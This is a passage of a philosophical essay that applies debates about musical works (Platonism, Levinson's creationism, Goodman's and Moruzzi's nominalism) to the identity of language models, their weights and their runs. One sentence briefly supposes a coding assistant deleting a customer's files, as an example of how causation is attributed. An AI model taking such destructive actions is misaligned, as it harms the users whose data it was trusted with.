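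Origins also matter less for models than for musical works. Dodd is a *sonicist*, meaning he thinks a work's identity depends only on how it sounds, so he would count the same notes by two composers as one work. Levinson disagrees, and says a theory must allow works to be created and must tie them to their composers and the means of performing them. But if two laboratories arrived at exactly the same weights for the same architecture, hardly anyone would say there were two functions.

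Some of this advantage, though, comes from defining a model as a function, which has no history. But people who ask whether a company trained its model on pirated books are asking about the model's history. A Platonist has to paraphrase this as a question about the training process or the weight file. The paraphrase works, but paraphrases of this kind make some philosophers suspicious of Platonism about music.

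### Whether developers create models

Irmak's *The Problem of Creation and Abstract Artifacts* sets out a short argument that nobody creates musical works. Musical works are abstract, abstract objects are causally inert, and creating something means causing it to exist. Platonists accept the conclusion, though most people would say that Beethoven created the Fifth. Others are so confident that composers create works that they reject a premise instead.

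Cantabrana explains how Kivy and Dodd try to make the conclusion easier to accept. Kivy argues that invention and discovery overlap, and compares Mozart to the logician Kurt Gödel, who discovered the theorem named after him. Dodd separates creativity from creation, using the example of Einstein, who was highly creative in arriving at special relativity but did not bring the facts it describes into existence.

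The comparison with science is limited, because the truth of special relativity depends on what the world is like, while neither the Fifth nor a trained model is true or false. Developers keep a model because it performs well. A chess opening might be a better comparison. The rules of chess determine in advance which sequences of moves are possible, and people say both that a player discovered an opening and that a player invented it. Developers also create the weight file, so "they created a new model" can be true of the file, even if it isn't true of the function.

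Kania (2013), in *Platonism vs. Nominalism in Contemporary Musical Ontology*, objects to Dodd's method. Dodd builds his theory on two features of works, that they are repeatable and that we can hear them in performances, before he considers the rest of musical practice, including the belief that composers create works. He then explains away whatever doesn't fit. Kania thinks that a theory of musical works should be judged against musical practice as a whole, just as a theory of numbers should be judged against mathematics. This objection is strong for symphonies but weaker for functions, since mathematicians don't ask when a function began to exist.

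### How an abstract object can be heard or have effects

If works are causally inert, they can't make an eardrum vibrate, so how can we hear them? Kivy answers that what we hear is the performance, and Wolterstorff that a listener hears both the symphony and a performance of it. Dodd argues that we can hear a work in a derivative sense, because we can hear its tokens. He compares this to hearing a person by hearing the sounds the person makes.

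*Musical Ontology and the Audibility of Musical Works* (Meléndez Gutiérrez 2023) argues that Dodd's solution fails. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review objects that Dodd doesn't allow his rivals the same move. We can truthfully say that we saw a river after seeing part of it, so a philosopher who thinks that performances are parts of a work could say that we hear the work by hearing one performance. If that is right, the derivative sense of "hear" may be acceptable but gives Platonism no advantage.

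A similar move works reasonably well for models. Suppose a coding assistant deletes a customer's files. A run on a particular server caused the loss, and the model caused it only in the sense that one of its runs did. General statements about the model can be read like those about the polar bear. "The model usually declines to write malware" means that something counts as a run of that model only if it gives a high probability to declining.

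The eternal function has no obvious role in its own discovery. Astronomers discover a planet partly because its light reaches their telescopes. In training, the starting weights, the data and the procedure fully explain the final weights, and the function contributes nothing. Platonists can reply that mathematical discovery is no different, since numbers don't cause anything either. But many philosophers already find it puzzling how we could know anything about causally inert objects, and this reply extends that puzzle to models.

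### Whether a run can break a norm

The closest equivalent in a run to an orchestra's wrong note is a hardware error. Suppose a memory fault flips one bit in a stored weight, and the server computes a probability of 0.2 for "play" after "The orchestra began to", where the model assigns 0.6. If the model is an ordinary type, the server has computed a different function, but if it is a norm-type, the server has run the original model incorrectly. Engineers treat this as a faulty run of the original model, because they call it an error and try to correct it. On this view, small rounding differences between processors would be within what the norm allows.

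Users complain about a different kind of failure. If the function gives high probability to a false statement, a run that outputs the statement has followed the function exactly. A run that draws an improbable word is also correct, so drawing "leave" with a probability of 0.1 is no more a mistake than drawing "play". Similarly, if an orchestra plays an ugly passage just as the composer wrote it, the complaint should be about the piece.

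A Platonist could reply that developers choose norms as well as functions. They want truthful and helpful answers, so there is a norm-type whose properly formed tokens are truthful and helpful runs, and a false answer is an improperly formed token. If types are eternal, this one is too. But it is not the model, because many different functions could have runs that meet the same standard. It is closer to what Turner calls a specification. The function itself seems to have only the norm that a machine should compute it correctly, whereas a composer prescribes each note.

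### Why the dispute with creationists may be a stalemate

None of these replies shows that creationism is false. Creationists can point out that people say composers create works, that composers revise them, and that works seem to belong to particular times. Platonists have a paraphrase or an explanation for each point. Platonists in turn cite the repeatability of works, and creationists reply that abstract objects that begin to exist can also have tokens. Citing more features of musical practice doesn't help much, because each side handles them in the same way.

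Dodd accepts that musical practice "does not speak to us with one voice" about when works exist or what makes two works the same. His disagreement with Kania is therefore largely about method. Kania treats the belief that composers create their works as evidence that a theory should respect, while Dodd treats it as a folk theory that philosophers can correct. Until they agree on how much such beliefs count, another example from music is unlikely to change either one's mind.

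Reicher's *What Is It to Compose a Musical Work?* (2000) argues that the creationist arguments fail, but that the two positions needn't conflict if interpreted in the right way. It separates the psychological senses of "create" and "discover" from the ontological ones. A composer can think of something nobody had thought of before, whether or not it already existed.

Developers on opposite sides could likewise agree about which weight files exist, which runs have taken place and what the consequences of losing the last copy would be. They would still disagree about whether a model first trained in 2026 already existed when Beethoven finished his Fifth Symphony.

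## Treating the model as a created abstract object (creationism)

Creationists would say that a model first trained in 2026 began to exist in 2026, just as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony began to exist when he composed it, even though both are abstract. Most creationists start from Levinson's paper *What a Musical Work Is* (1980). In *Is there an Ontological Musical Common Sense?*, Ruta (2013) says the practice of testing theories of musical works against people's ordinary beliefs about music began with that paper.

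### Levinson's three requirements

Levinson's first requirement is that composers bring their works into existence by composing them. The second is that composers in different contexts make different works, even if every note is the same. One of his examples is Schoenberg's *Pierrot Lunaire*, from 1912. Levinson argues that if Richard Strauss had written the same notes in 1897, his piece would have been more bizarre and upsetting than Schoenberg's, because it would have stood out more from earlier music. Since a work can't be more bizarre than itself, the two pieces would have been different works.

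The third requirement is that the means of performance belong to the work. Paganini's Caprice no. 17 is virtuosic because it is hard to play on the violin. If it were only a pattern of violin-like sounds, which a synthesiser could easily produce, we would have no reason to call it virtuosic.

A sound structure on its own fails all three tests, since it has always existed, would be the same for Strauss and Schoenberg, and doesn't include any instruments. Levinson therefore identifies the work with an *indicated structure*. *The Problem of Creation and Abstract Artifacts* gives his full formula:

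$$\text{work} = S/PM\text{-as-indicated-by-}X\text{-at-}t$$

$S$ is the sound structure, $PM$ the means of performance, $X$ the composer and $t$ the time. Roughly, a composer indicates a structure by selecting it and prescribing it as the one to play. The structure already existed, but the composer's act creates a second object, which could not have had a different composer or date.

Irmak applies the formula to Beethoven's Seventh Symphony and Windows 7. Under it, the symphony is a sound structure as indicated by Beethoven in 1811–12, and Windows 7 is an algorithm as indicated by its engineers in 2009. Llama 3 70B would then be a function as indicated by Meta's developers in 2024.

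The violin's counterpart is less obvious. The architecture is a better candidate than the hardware, since hardly anyone thinks a model becomes a different model when it moves to another make of processor. In principle, a table could list every possible prompt together with the probabilities that Llama 3 70B would compute for it. The table would be far too big to build, but it would represent the same function as the model. Most engineers would deny that the table was Llama 3 70B, and Levinson's third requirement gives them a reason.

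### Two laboratories with identical weights

Two laboratories that know nothing of each other could end up with the same weights, bit for bit. This would essentially never happen by luck alone, but training is a computation, so they would get the same file if they happened to use the same architecture, data, settings and seed on machines that rounded numbers in the same way.

A Platonist would say that the two laboratories found one function. On Levinson's formula there are two models, because $X$ differs. If the second laboratory had copied the file, there would be one model with two copies, since copying is not a new act of indication.

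Irmak gives a similar example about ordinary software. Two programmers independently write the same algorithm at the same time, one for a large company and the other as a student. Millions of people install the company's program, which becomes expensive, popular and perhaps pretentious. The student's program stays on one computer and is none of these things, so Irmak concludes that they are two different programs.

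This argument is weaker than it looks. A Platonist can say that the same program is popular under one name and unknown under another, much as a song can be a hit for one singer and a flop for the next. The *Pierrot Lunaire* example has a similar weakness, because a critic can say that the same piece would merely have sounded more bizarre to audiences in 1897.

Creationists handle questions about a model's history better than Platonists do. Suppose the first laboratory bought licences for the books in its training data, while the second downloaded the same books from a pirate site. The question "Did the developers train this model on pirated books?" then seems to have a different answer for each laboratory's model. A creationist can take the question literally, without the paraphrase that a Platonist needs, because each model's origin is part of what it is. For safety testing, however, it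 does not matter whether the laboratories have one model or two. Both compute the same function, so a result about how one responds to a prompt also holds for the other.

Some creationist theories count works differently from Levinson's. Friedell (2017), in *Music and Vague Existence*, imagines that Beethoven and a distant duplicate of him each compose a symphony with the same sound structure. On one theory he considers, a symphony is the stretch of a sound structure's existence that begins when someone indicates it. The two composers therefore produce one symphony if they finish at the same instant, but two if one finishes a nanosecond earlier. Friedell finds it odd that a nanosecond should matter.

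### Who selects the weights

An optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights, set the weights of Llama 3 70B. Nobody chose them the way Beethoven chose the notes of his Seventh Symphony. The optimizer has no intention of making anything, so it is a poor candidate for $X$.

*The Problem of Creation and Abstract Artifacts*, a later paper by Irmak, holds that to create an artifact, a person must at least intend to make something of that kind. A carpenter who makes a table also produces offcuts, but only the table is an artifact, because it is what the carpenter set out to make. Developers meet this condition because they set out to make a language model, and they don't need to have any particular number in mind. The intermediate versions that the training program saves are more like offcuts.

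Still, Levinson's formula requires a composer to select a symphony's notes, not just to want to make a symphony. John Cage's *Music of Changes* (1951), a long piece for solo piano, shows how loose that selection can be. Cage drew up charts of sounds, silences, durations and dynamics. He then tossed coins to pick figures from the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination, and each of its 64 figures corresponded to a place on a chart. He wrote out the results in detailed notation and published the piece as his own, and he is credited as its composer even though he used coins. If Cage could indicate a structure by adopting the results of coin tosses, developers can presumably indicate a set of weights by adopting the optimizer's output.

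Cage knew much more than developers do about what he was adopting. He had put every sound on the charts himself and could read the finished score, whereas developers can't read billions of weights and have to learn about a model by testing it. But he had agreed in advance to accept whatever the coin tosses produced, while developers routinely discard versions that test badly. They do more choosing than Cage did, but they choose between whole models whose details they don't know. It is hard to say whether that is enough to count as indicating, partly because Levinson's notion of indicating is unclear. Friedell, who is sympathetic to creationism, calls it "mysterious exactly what an indicated sound structure is".

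Accidental creation is also a problem for the intention test. Suppose an engineer starts a training job only to check that some new machines work, forgets about it, and comes back to a capable model. By Irmak's test, the engineer has produced a model but not created one. Friedell (2021), in *Creating abstract objects*, raises the same problem using Ursula Le Guin as an example. If she had written *The Left Hand of Darkness* while intending not to create a novel, she would plausibly have created one anyway. The philosopher Wesley Cray proposes that people create something inadvertently if the same actions, with the right intention added, would have created it on purpose. This gives the natural answer that the engineer created the model. But Friedell points out that, by the same reasoning, someone who makes a soap dish that happens to look like an ashtray would have made an ashtray.

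### Updates and revisions

Irmak thinks Levinson is on the right track but objects that indicated structures can't survive revision. If a composer changes a few bars, the structure is different, so on Levinson's account the work is too. Irmak thinks the same work has changed, provided the revision isn't radical. Levinson could reply that the composer had indicated a slightly vague structure that covers both versions. Irmak answers that nothing would then have been revised, since the vague structure covered the second version from the start.

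The problem is worse for software, which changes often. Firefox 6.0.2 differed from 6.0.1 only in fixing two bugs, and nobody thought it was a new browser. Irmak holds that a program is an abstract artifact that has one algorithm at a time, which can be replaced by another. A program is therefore not a type, because types are usually taken to be unchangeable. It begins to exist when its authors, intending to make a program, select an algorithm and write it down.

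Friedell, in *How to Change an Artwork*, suggests that a symphony can change even though it has no location, because it changes when the rules about it do. In his view a symphony is a created object without parts. It "has" certain notes only in the sense that standard performances of it should include them. Tchaikovsky revised his Second Symphony in 1879, seven years after composing it, by changing what orchestras should play. If Friedell and some friends performed it without the opening horn solo, they would change their performance but not the symphony, because orchestras defer to Tchaikovsky and not to Friedell. In jazz, performers have more power to change a work. "In the Shade of the Old Apple Tree" lost its original verse after Louis Armstrong, Bing Crosby and others had performed it.

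A. R. J. Fisher and Caterina Moruzzi object that a new rule about a symphony doesn't change the symphony, just as your dog doesn't change when a neighbour buys a bigger one. Friedell accepts that only the symphony's relations to other things change, but he doubts that this rules out a real change, since people say they changed in a year when they married and had a child.

Friedell's account fits chatbots well. A company can release new weights under an existing name, and the chatbot's users then get runs of the new weights. Someone who downloads an open model and fine-tunes it can't change the original this way, because other users don't defer to them.

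But the update keeps the named product and replaces the function behind it, so creationists have to decide which of the two they mean by "the model". On Levinson's formula, each update creates a new model. On Irmak's account, the model can survive the update, but then a safety test from last month may no longer describe how the same model behaves today.

### When a retired model ceases to exist

Platonists think a model can't be destroyed. Irmak thinks a program can, though only if four conditions hold together:

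1. Its authors no longer exist.
2. All of its copies are gone.
3. Nobody ever executes it again.
4. Nobody remembers it.

Irmak's example is NIM, a game that the British company Ferranti built a computer, the NIMROD, to play in 1951. A museum in Berlin has a replica. If that replica and every other copy disappeared, and everyone who knew about the game forgot it, NIM would cease to exist. Someone who later came up with the same algorithm would create a new program, even if they also called it NIM.

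The first condition makes sense for a composer who loses the only manuscript and can write the piece out again. Developers who have retired a model, meaning they no longer offer it, can't write out its weights again. They might be able to repeat the training exactly, but only with the original code, data and seed, so their own survival does little to preserve the model.

The third condition also adds little. An orchestra can play from memory after its sheet music has been destroyed, but a computer can't run a model without the weights, so a copy of them exists whenever the model is running.

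Some conductors know the Fifth by heart and could write it down, but nobody can remember billions of weights. Reading out the 70 billion weights of Llama 3 70B at one per second would take more than 2,200 years. Former users may remember how a retired model wrote, but Irmak's wording leaves it unclear whether such memories would keep the model in existence. One passage requires that someone "remembers the algorithm", while another mentions only memories about the program. On the looser reading, a model would exist for as long as people remembered it, even if nobody could run it again. The stricter reading makes more sense, because people could restore the program from a memory of the algorithm.

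A symphony can survive in scores, in recordings or in people's heads, but a model's survival depends almost entirely on whether somebody keeps a copy of its file and the code needed to run it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment doesn't cover every intermediate version from training. A Claude model that Anthropic has retired is therefore like a symphony that no orchestra plays but whose score is in a library. The developer of an open model such as Llama 3 70B couldn't destroy it even by deleting all of its own files, because thousands of other people have copies.

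If every copy vanished, repeating the training might still produce the same weights. For Irmak, who repeated it would determine whether the result was the same model. If the original developers were still around, the first condition would not have been met, so the model would never have ceased to exist. But a different team repeating the training a century later would create a new model, even if its weights were identical.

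### How anyone could create something abstract

Creationism assumes that people can create abstract objects, which Platonists deny because they think such objects are causally inert. Friedell, in his survey of the debate, attributes this objection to Dodd. Friedell also reports that Ben Caplan and Carl Matheson, in *Can a Musical Work Be Created?* (2004), found no good basis for the claim that nothing can causally affect an abstract object. Caplan and Matheson aren't creationists about abstract works, though. In 2006 they defended the view that a musical work is the collection of its performances.

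In a later paper, Irmak accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that abstract objects are causally inert, but denies that creation is a causal relation. A carpenter making a table acts on pieces of wood, not on the table, which doesn't exist yet. Similarly, developers act on computers and data. Once they have brought about everything the model depends on, the model exists, without anyone having acted on an abstract object.

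Irmak uses a version of *ontological dependence* in which $x$ depends on $y$ if, necessarily, $x$ exists only if $y$ does. On a Levinson-style account, a symphony depends in this way on its structure, its composer and the composer's act of indicating that structure.

Dependence alone isn't enough to bring something into existence. Caesar's assassination depended on Caesar, but his existence didn't guarantee it. Irmak replies that some objects are guaranteed to exist once the things they depend on exist. Many philosophers think, for example, that the set whose only member is the Eiffel Tower began to exist when workers finished the tower, although nobody did anything to the set. Even Dodd agrees, and calls the set "an ontological free lunch". This makes it hard for him to insist that a symphony couldn't begin to exist in a similar way.

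This is a good reply to the charge that created abstract objects are impossible. It is a weaker reason to believe in them, since someone who doubts that indicated structures exist will also doubt that a structure, a composer and an act of selection guarantee one. Friedell notes that on some theories of causation, an event affects an object if something true of the object would have been false without the event. Composing would then count as causing, which would undermine Irmak's reply but might suit other creationists.

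Another objection concerns the moment of creation. Many philosophers hold that existence can't be vague, and Friedell expresses this as a principle:

$$\nabla \exists x\, Fx \rightarrow \exists x\, \nabla Fx$$

The principle is that if it is indeterminate whether ($\nabla$) there is an $F$, then something is a borderline case of an $F$. When children build a sandcastle, it's unclear for a while whether there is a castle yet, but there is definitely a heap of sand, and the heap is a borderline castle. As Beethoven wrote the last note of his Ninth Symphony, it was likewise unclear for a moment whether the symphony existed, but it is hard to find anything that was a borderline symphony at that moment. The sound structure doesn't qualify, because for Levinson it is a different object from the work.

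It is unclear whether a model exists yet for a longer period than it is for a musical work. A model might begin to exist with the last weight update of main training, after months of fine-tuning, or when its developers approve it for release.

Friedell describes a way to avoid vague existence, using an idea from the philosopher Kit Fine. Fine thinks that for every property a thing has, there is a further object, the thing *qua* having that property. The Eiffel Tower qua tall is one such object and the Eiffel Tower qua famous is another. For each precise meaning of "indicated", there would then be a definite object with a definite starting point, and it would be unclear only which of them was the Ninth Symphony. This requires an enormous number of objects that nobody had noticed. Friedell finds it more promising to say that a symphony comes into existence out of nothing, though he admits that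 this implies vague existence.

### Which pieces people count as the same work

Creationism's main advantage over Platonism, if it has one, is that it agrees better with what people believe about music. For a long time, philosophers simply asserted what those beliefs were. Levinson thought it intuitive that composers create works, and Kivy found it just as intuitive that they discover them. Some researchers have now asked people, and Mikalonytė's *Experimental Ontology of Music* describes their methods.

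Christopher Bartel gave participants short written stories about pairs of pop performances. In one, a tribute band plays AC/DC's "Back in Black" so well that nobody could tell its recording from one by AC/DC. Participants rated each pair from 1 (definitely the same song) to 6 (definitely different songs). They tended to count the tribute band's version as the same song. But when two versions differed in emotional tone, one humble and the other dramatic, 61 percent said they were different songs.

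Mikalonytė and Dranseika (2020), in *Intuitions on the Individuation of Musical Works. An Empirical Study*, used seven stories about classical music and found a different result for emotion. Between 72 and 76 percent of participants said that two performances that differed only in expression were of the same work. In another story, which is close to the case of the two laboratories, a twentieth-century composer accidentally writes a string quartet identical to an eighteenth-century one that the composer has never heard of. Participants tended to say these were two works. They didn't think a change of instrument made a different work.

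These answers support Levinson's second requirement and count against his third, but the support may depend on how researchers ask the question. The story about the quartets draws attention to two separate acts of composing, whereas listeners to two identical recordings have only the sound to go by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy of Art and Aesthetics* (2024) reports that when Nemesio Puy repeated this kind of experiment with real music, participants were even more inclined to judge by sound alone, especially if he asked them straight after the music and gave them no background.

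In a later experiment, reported in *The Role of Teleological Thinking in Judgments of Persistence of Musical Works*, Mikalonytė and Dranseika (2022) tested whether people think a musical work remains the same work when it is changed over time. In one story, a composer writes a piano trio called "Death" about a man who starves himself, and thirty years later either keeps that purpose or announces that the trio is really about Giordano Bruno, who was burned to death. Other versions varied whether the score changed and whether the original composer or someone else changed it. Participants rated two concerts from 1 (definitely the same work) to 5 (definitely two works). Their answers depended strongly on whether the sound changed and only weakly on whether the purpose changed, and who made the change seemed to matter little. This poses a difficulty for Irmak, who relies on the belief that works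 survive revision, although Irmak could reply that the changes in the stories were too large.

None of these experiments tested whether people think composers create works, which is where creationists and Platonists disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, as of 2024 nobody had tested what people think about how works begin or cease to exist. The participants in the studies Mikalonytė reviews all came from Europe or the United States, and the questions were about music, so extending the answers to language models would be a guess.

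Even a clear majority might not settle the matter. Mikalonytė, in *Musical Works Are Mind-Independent Artifacts*, argues that people can be wrong about what musical works are, even though people make them, just as they can be wrong about what water is. She accepts that composers create their works, but she finds it unclear what creating an abstract object would mean, and concludes that musical works must be concrete.

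## Treating the model as nothing beyond its copies and runs (nominalism)

Nominalists agree with Mikalonytė that no musical work is an abstract object. Some try to identify the work with something concrete, and others conclude that there are no works. For a language model, the concrete things are the stored copies of the weight file, the machines that hold them, and the inference runs. A nominalist can't say that Llama 3 70B is a function, because functions are abstract. But Kania points out that nominalists about music can still believe in numbers. Similarly, a nominalist about models could accept that the function exists and deny only that it is the model.

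### Goodman's class of correct performances

Nelson Goodman set out the best-known nominalist theory of music in *Languages of Art* (1968). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) quotes his definition of a musical work as "the class of performances compliant with a character", where the character is the score. By this definition, Beethoven's Fifth is the class of all performances that follow its score exactly. The theory appeals to people who, like Goodman, want to believe only in particular things.

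The score has to determine which performances belong to the work. Each of those performances must also determine the score, so that a listener with a perfect ear could write it down after hearing any one of them. Goodman calls a system of symbols that allows this a *notation*. It has to meet five requirements, two about marks and three about what the marks stand for:

1. Each mark belongs to at most one character. No mark can be both an "a" and a "d".
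2. It is always possible, in principle, to tell which character a mark belongs to. A digital display passes this test, but a needle on a continuous scale doesn't.
3. No character is ambiguous. The English word "cape" fails, because it can mean a piece of land or a piece of clothing.
4. No two characters apply to the same thing. "Man" and "doctor" fail, since some men are doctors.
5. It is always possible, in principle, to tell which character a thing complies with.

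Notes on a stave mostly meet all five requirements, but tempo markings don't, so two performances of one work can sound very different and both comply with the score.

### Whether a weight file is a score

A weight file easily meets the requirements on marks because a computer reads each of its bits as either 0 or 1. The file is also unambiguous, provided the architecture and number format stay the same.

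It fails at the fourth requirement. Suppose a run continues "The orchestra began to" with "tune". The run complies equally with a file that gives "tune" a probability of 0.3 and a file that gives it 0.2. The final step of the forward pass gives every token a probability above zero, except where rounding makes it zero, so nearly any model with the same vocabulary could have produced nearly any reply. This also means we can't tell from the reply which file the machine was running, so the fifth requirement fails too.

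Someone who also saw the probabilities at every step would know more, but still not enough to determine the model's file. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a reply of 200 tokens involves 20 million probabilities, or 320 million bits at 16 bits each. A file like Llama 3 70B's has 1.12 trillion bits, 3,500 times as many, so many different files must share the same record. The run determines the file only if it includes everything that happens inside the machine, because the machine reads the weights during the run. Recovering the file that way amounts to copying it, like photographing the conductor's copy of a score.

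Goodman's category of a *script* fits better. A script is a text that meets only his requirements on marks, and the standard example is a novel. He identifies a novel with its text, meaning the class of all inscriptions with the same spelling and punctuation. By the same reasoning, Llama 3 70B would be the class of all accurate copies of its weight file. Running the model would be something people do with it, like reading a novel aloud.

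On this view, the two laboratories with identical weights would have one model between them, whereas Levinson would count two. Goodman takes the same position on a story by Jorge Luis Borges, in which a French author called Pierre Menard tries to write a novel that matches *Don Quixote* word for word. Goodman holds that Menard only produced another inscription of Cervantes's text.

### Changing one weight at a time

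Goodman's theory is notorious for implying that a brilliant performance with a single wrong note isn't a performance of the work, while even the worst performance counts as one if it has no wrong notes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an objection from Ridley's *Brilliant Performances* (2013) that if the flawed performance isn't a performance of the work, it is hard to see what it is a brilliant performance of. Goodman is still happy for people to say in everyday speech that a pianist who missed a note played a Chopin polonaise, just as they can call the earth spherical.

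*Ontmusic14. Critique of Nelson Goodman's Perfection Requirement for song identity* quotes his reason for being so strict. If we allow even one wrong note, he argues, a series of one-note errors can take us "all the way from Beethoven's Fifth Symphony to Three Blind Mice". Suppose we count an orchestra's performance as the Fifth despite one wrong note. Someone writes down exactly what the orchestra played, and a second orchestra plays from the new score with another wrong note. If A is the same work as B, and B is the same work as C, then A is the same work as C. After enough steps, we would have to say that an orchestra playing "Three Blind Mice" was playing Beethoven's Fifth.

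The same argument can be made about weights. Suppose someone replaces the first weight in the Llama 3 70B file with the first weight from a file that has the same architecture but random weights, then does the same with the second weight, and so on. After about 70 billion replacements, the two files are identical. A few weights matter a lot, but most of the replacements would make no difference a user could notice. If changing one weight never gives a different model, then Llama 3 70B is the same model as one that outputs gibberish.

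Goodman would say that the first replacement gives a different model. Orchestras rarely meet this standard, but computers routinely do. Engineers check a downloaded file by computing a checksum, a short number derived from the file's contents, and comparing it with the one the developer published. If a single bit is wrong, the checksums will almost certainly differ. Because the engineers compare each copy with the original rather than with the previous copy, errors can't build up as they do in Goodman's chain. The same engineers are less strict about naming models, since they keep a model's name after rounding its weights.

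One could also reply that the argument proves too much. It has the same form as the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Most people conclude that "heap" is a vague word, and few that removing one grain destroys the heap. "The same model" may be vague in the same way, in which case no particular replacement makes Llama 3 70B disappear.

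### Why a class is the wrong kind of thing

Goodman's theory faces two objections even if we accept his strictness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a composer who writes a guitar piece and performs it three times, each time with a wrong note in bar 8. If the piece is the class of those three performances, it seems to contain the wrong note. If the performances don't count because of the mistake, nobody has ever performed the piece.

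The other objection is that a work could have had more or fewer performances. Musicians could have played Thelonious Monk's "Straight, No Chaser" two more times than they did, and it would have been the same piece. But a class with two more members is a different class. Identifying a model with the class of its copies instead of its runs doesn't avoid the problem, since one more download would then have made Llama 3 70B a different model.

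Unperformed works are an even bigger problem for the theory. If nobody has ever performed a symphony, the class of its performances is empty. There is only one empty class, so all unperformed symphonies would be the same symphony. Classes are also an awkward choice for a nominalist, because philosophers usually count them as abstract objects.

### Adding the performances together

In *Defending Musical Perdurantism*, Caplan and Matheson (2006) defend the view that a musical work is a *fusion* of its performances, a single whole made up of them as a forest is made up of trees. They want to avoid questions about how anyone could experience an abstract work. On their view, Beethoven's Fifth is a concrete object scattered across many concert halls since 1808, and each audience hears a part of it.

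*Defending Musical Stage Theory* (de Jong, 2025) describes two versions of the view. The expansive version counts scores and recordings as parts of the work along with performances, while the austere version counts only performances. Critics complained that it was unclear how silent scores could belong to the same whole as performances. The austere version avoids this objection but leaves gaps, because no part of the Fifth is present when nobody is playing it.

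The expansive version suits language models better than it suits symphonies. Every run physically involves a copy of the weight file, so it is not strange to count both as parts of one thing. A retired model would also still exist when no machine is running it, because copies remain in storage. Llama 3 70B would then be a large scattered object made of stored files and runs, and a user would deal with a small part of it. Two runs that shared the computation of their opening would overlap, because that computation would be part of both.

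A fusion may also avoid the objection about extra performances. An oak could have had one more leaf and still been the same oak. If fusions are like oaks in this respect, Llama 3 70B could have had one more run and still been the same model. Some philosophers deny that a fusion could have had an extra part, and they would have to say the same about the oak if it is just the fusion of its parts.

Kania summarises other ways Chris Tillman has suggested a work could be concrete. In one, the work is wholly present in each of its performances. In another, it is in the same places as its performances but isn't identical to them and doesn't have them as parts, which even Tillman calls weird. All these views are attractive because they make works ordinary things, like tables and cats. But a table is never wholly present in two places at once, whereas two orchestras can play the same symphony at the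 same time, and a single processor may run a model for hundreds of users together. This is easier to explain if the work or model is a fusion, which only needs to have different parts in different places.

### When every run contains the same mistake

Suppose every performance of Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* has included wrong notes. If the work is nothing but its performances, it seems the work must include them too. Tillman and Spencer reply in *Musical materialism and the inheritance problem* that a whole needn't have every feature that all its parts share. For example, each part of a cat may weigh less than nine pounds while the cat weighs more.

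Critics can then ask where a work gets its correct notes from, if not from its performances. Tillman and Spencer suggest that the performances may depend on the work. They compare this with quantum entanglement, in which describing each part separately doesn't capture the state of the whole system. They admit that there may be no further explanation of how a symphony can be like this. Their other, simpler suggestion is that the composer's intentions could settle which notes are correct, even if those intentions aren't part of the work and no orchestra has ever got the notes right.

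A similar case could easily arise with a model. Suppose a bug in a company's serving software corrupts one attention layer, and every run so far has used this software. Engineers would blame the runs and not the model, as they would with a memory fault. The developers had no intentions about each weight, so the engineers couldn't appeal to those, but they could appeal to the file, which is a physical object and fixes every number that a correct run must use. A nominalist who counts copies as well as runs can therefore explain this mistake without any mysterious features of the whole.

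### Each performance as the work itself

Moruzzi (2016), in *An Alternative Account of the Ontology of Musical Works*, argues that if a work is the fusion of its performances, listeners still can't hear the whole work, because nobody can hear every performance of Beethoven's Fifth. In Moruzzi's *stage theory*, each performance is itself the work, so anyone who hears a whole performance has heard a whole work. Applied to language models, each run would be a model. A user would interact directly with the whole model, and there would be no abstract model in addition to the run.

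This seems to give far too many works. Moruzzi answers with an example from Ted Sider, the philosopher whose theory of time inspired the view. Jane asks how many roads she must cross to reach a farm, and the right answer is three, even if the three roads join up miles away. For her purposes, each stretch counts as a road, though a mapmaker would count only one. Similarly, "I enjoyed the symphony last night" is about one performance, while "the symphony had its premiere in 1808" seems to be about many performances together. Moruzzi calls what we have in mind in the second case the *work-as-construct*, a body of information that helps us communicate, and denies that it is a further thing that exists.

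If only runs exist, "these two runs are of the same model" can't mean that both are related to some third thing. It has to describe a relation between the runs. Moruzzi groups performances by three conditions:

- They have a causal link to the same act of composition, because the performers were trying to follow the same instructions.
- The performers intended to play that composition.
- The performances sound sufficiently alike.

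The causal condition is easy to apply to models, since two runs meet it if both machines used copies that come from the same training. The required intention can belong to whoever set up the servers. Similarity is harder to apply, because a sonnet and a corrected tax form have almost nothing in common even if the same model wrote both. The comparison has to be between what the two machines would do with the same prompt. A nominalist can explain what they would do by pointing to the physical copies, but then the account needs the copies as well as the runs.

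| Runs to compare | Causal link | Same intention | Similar on the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two exact copies on different servers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An original and a rounded version | Yes | Usually | Mostly |
| An original and a fine-tuned version | Yes | No | Partly |
| An open model and a copy that someone sells as their own work | Yes | No | Yes |
| Identical weights from two independent laboratories | No | No | Yes |

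Moruzzi treats mixed cases as a strength of the theory. An arrangement of a song has a causal link to the song and sounds like it, but its performers intend to play the arrangement rather than the original. Fine-tuned models are much like arrangements. Which conditions matter depends on the purpose of the comparison. In a dispute about copying, the causal link would matter most, while a safety tester cares mainly about behaviour and can ignore where the weights came from.

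Moruzzi also thinks the first two conditions, the causal link and the intention, stop the slide to "Three Blind Mice" that similarity alone would allow. This works if somebody replaces weights on purpose, since someone turning Llama 3 70B into gibberish no longer intends to run Llama 3 70B. But it fails if memory faults change the weights unnoticed, because both conditions are still met. We can then tell that the model is gone only from the loss of similarity to the original.

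### De Jong's repairs to stage theory

The philosopher Philip Letts has raised several objections to stage theory, and de Jong tries to answer them. One is that a performance is too long to be a stage, because Sider's stages last only an instant. De Jong replaces these stages with events as the philosopher Donald Davidson understood them, which can be any length. A song, its chorus or a single chord can each count as one event.

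This rescues the theory for music, but it doesn't settle which events are the basic units for chatbots. A single forward pass, a run and a whole conversation are all events, so Congdon could choose the forward pass and Chalmers something much longer. Davidson's account gives no reason to prefer either. At least the end of a run is clear. De Jong says a performance ends when the musicians and audience agree that it has, whereas a run ends at a special token or a length limit, whether or not anyone agrees.

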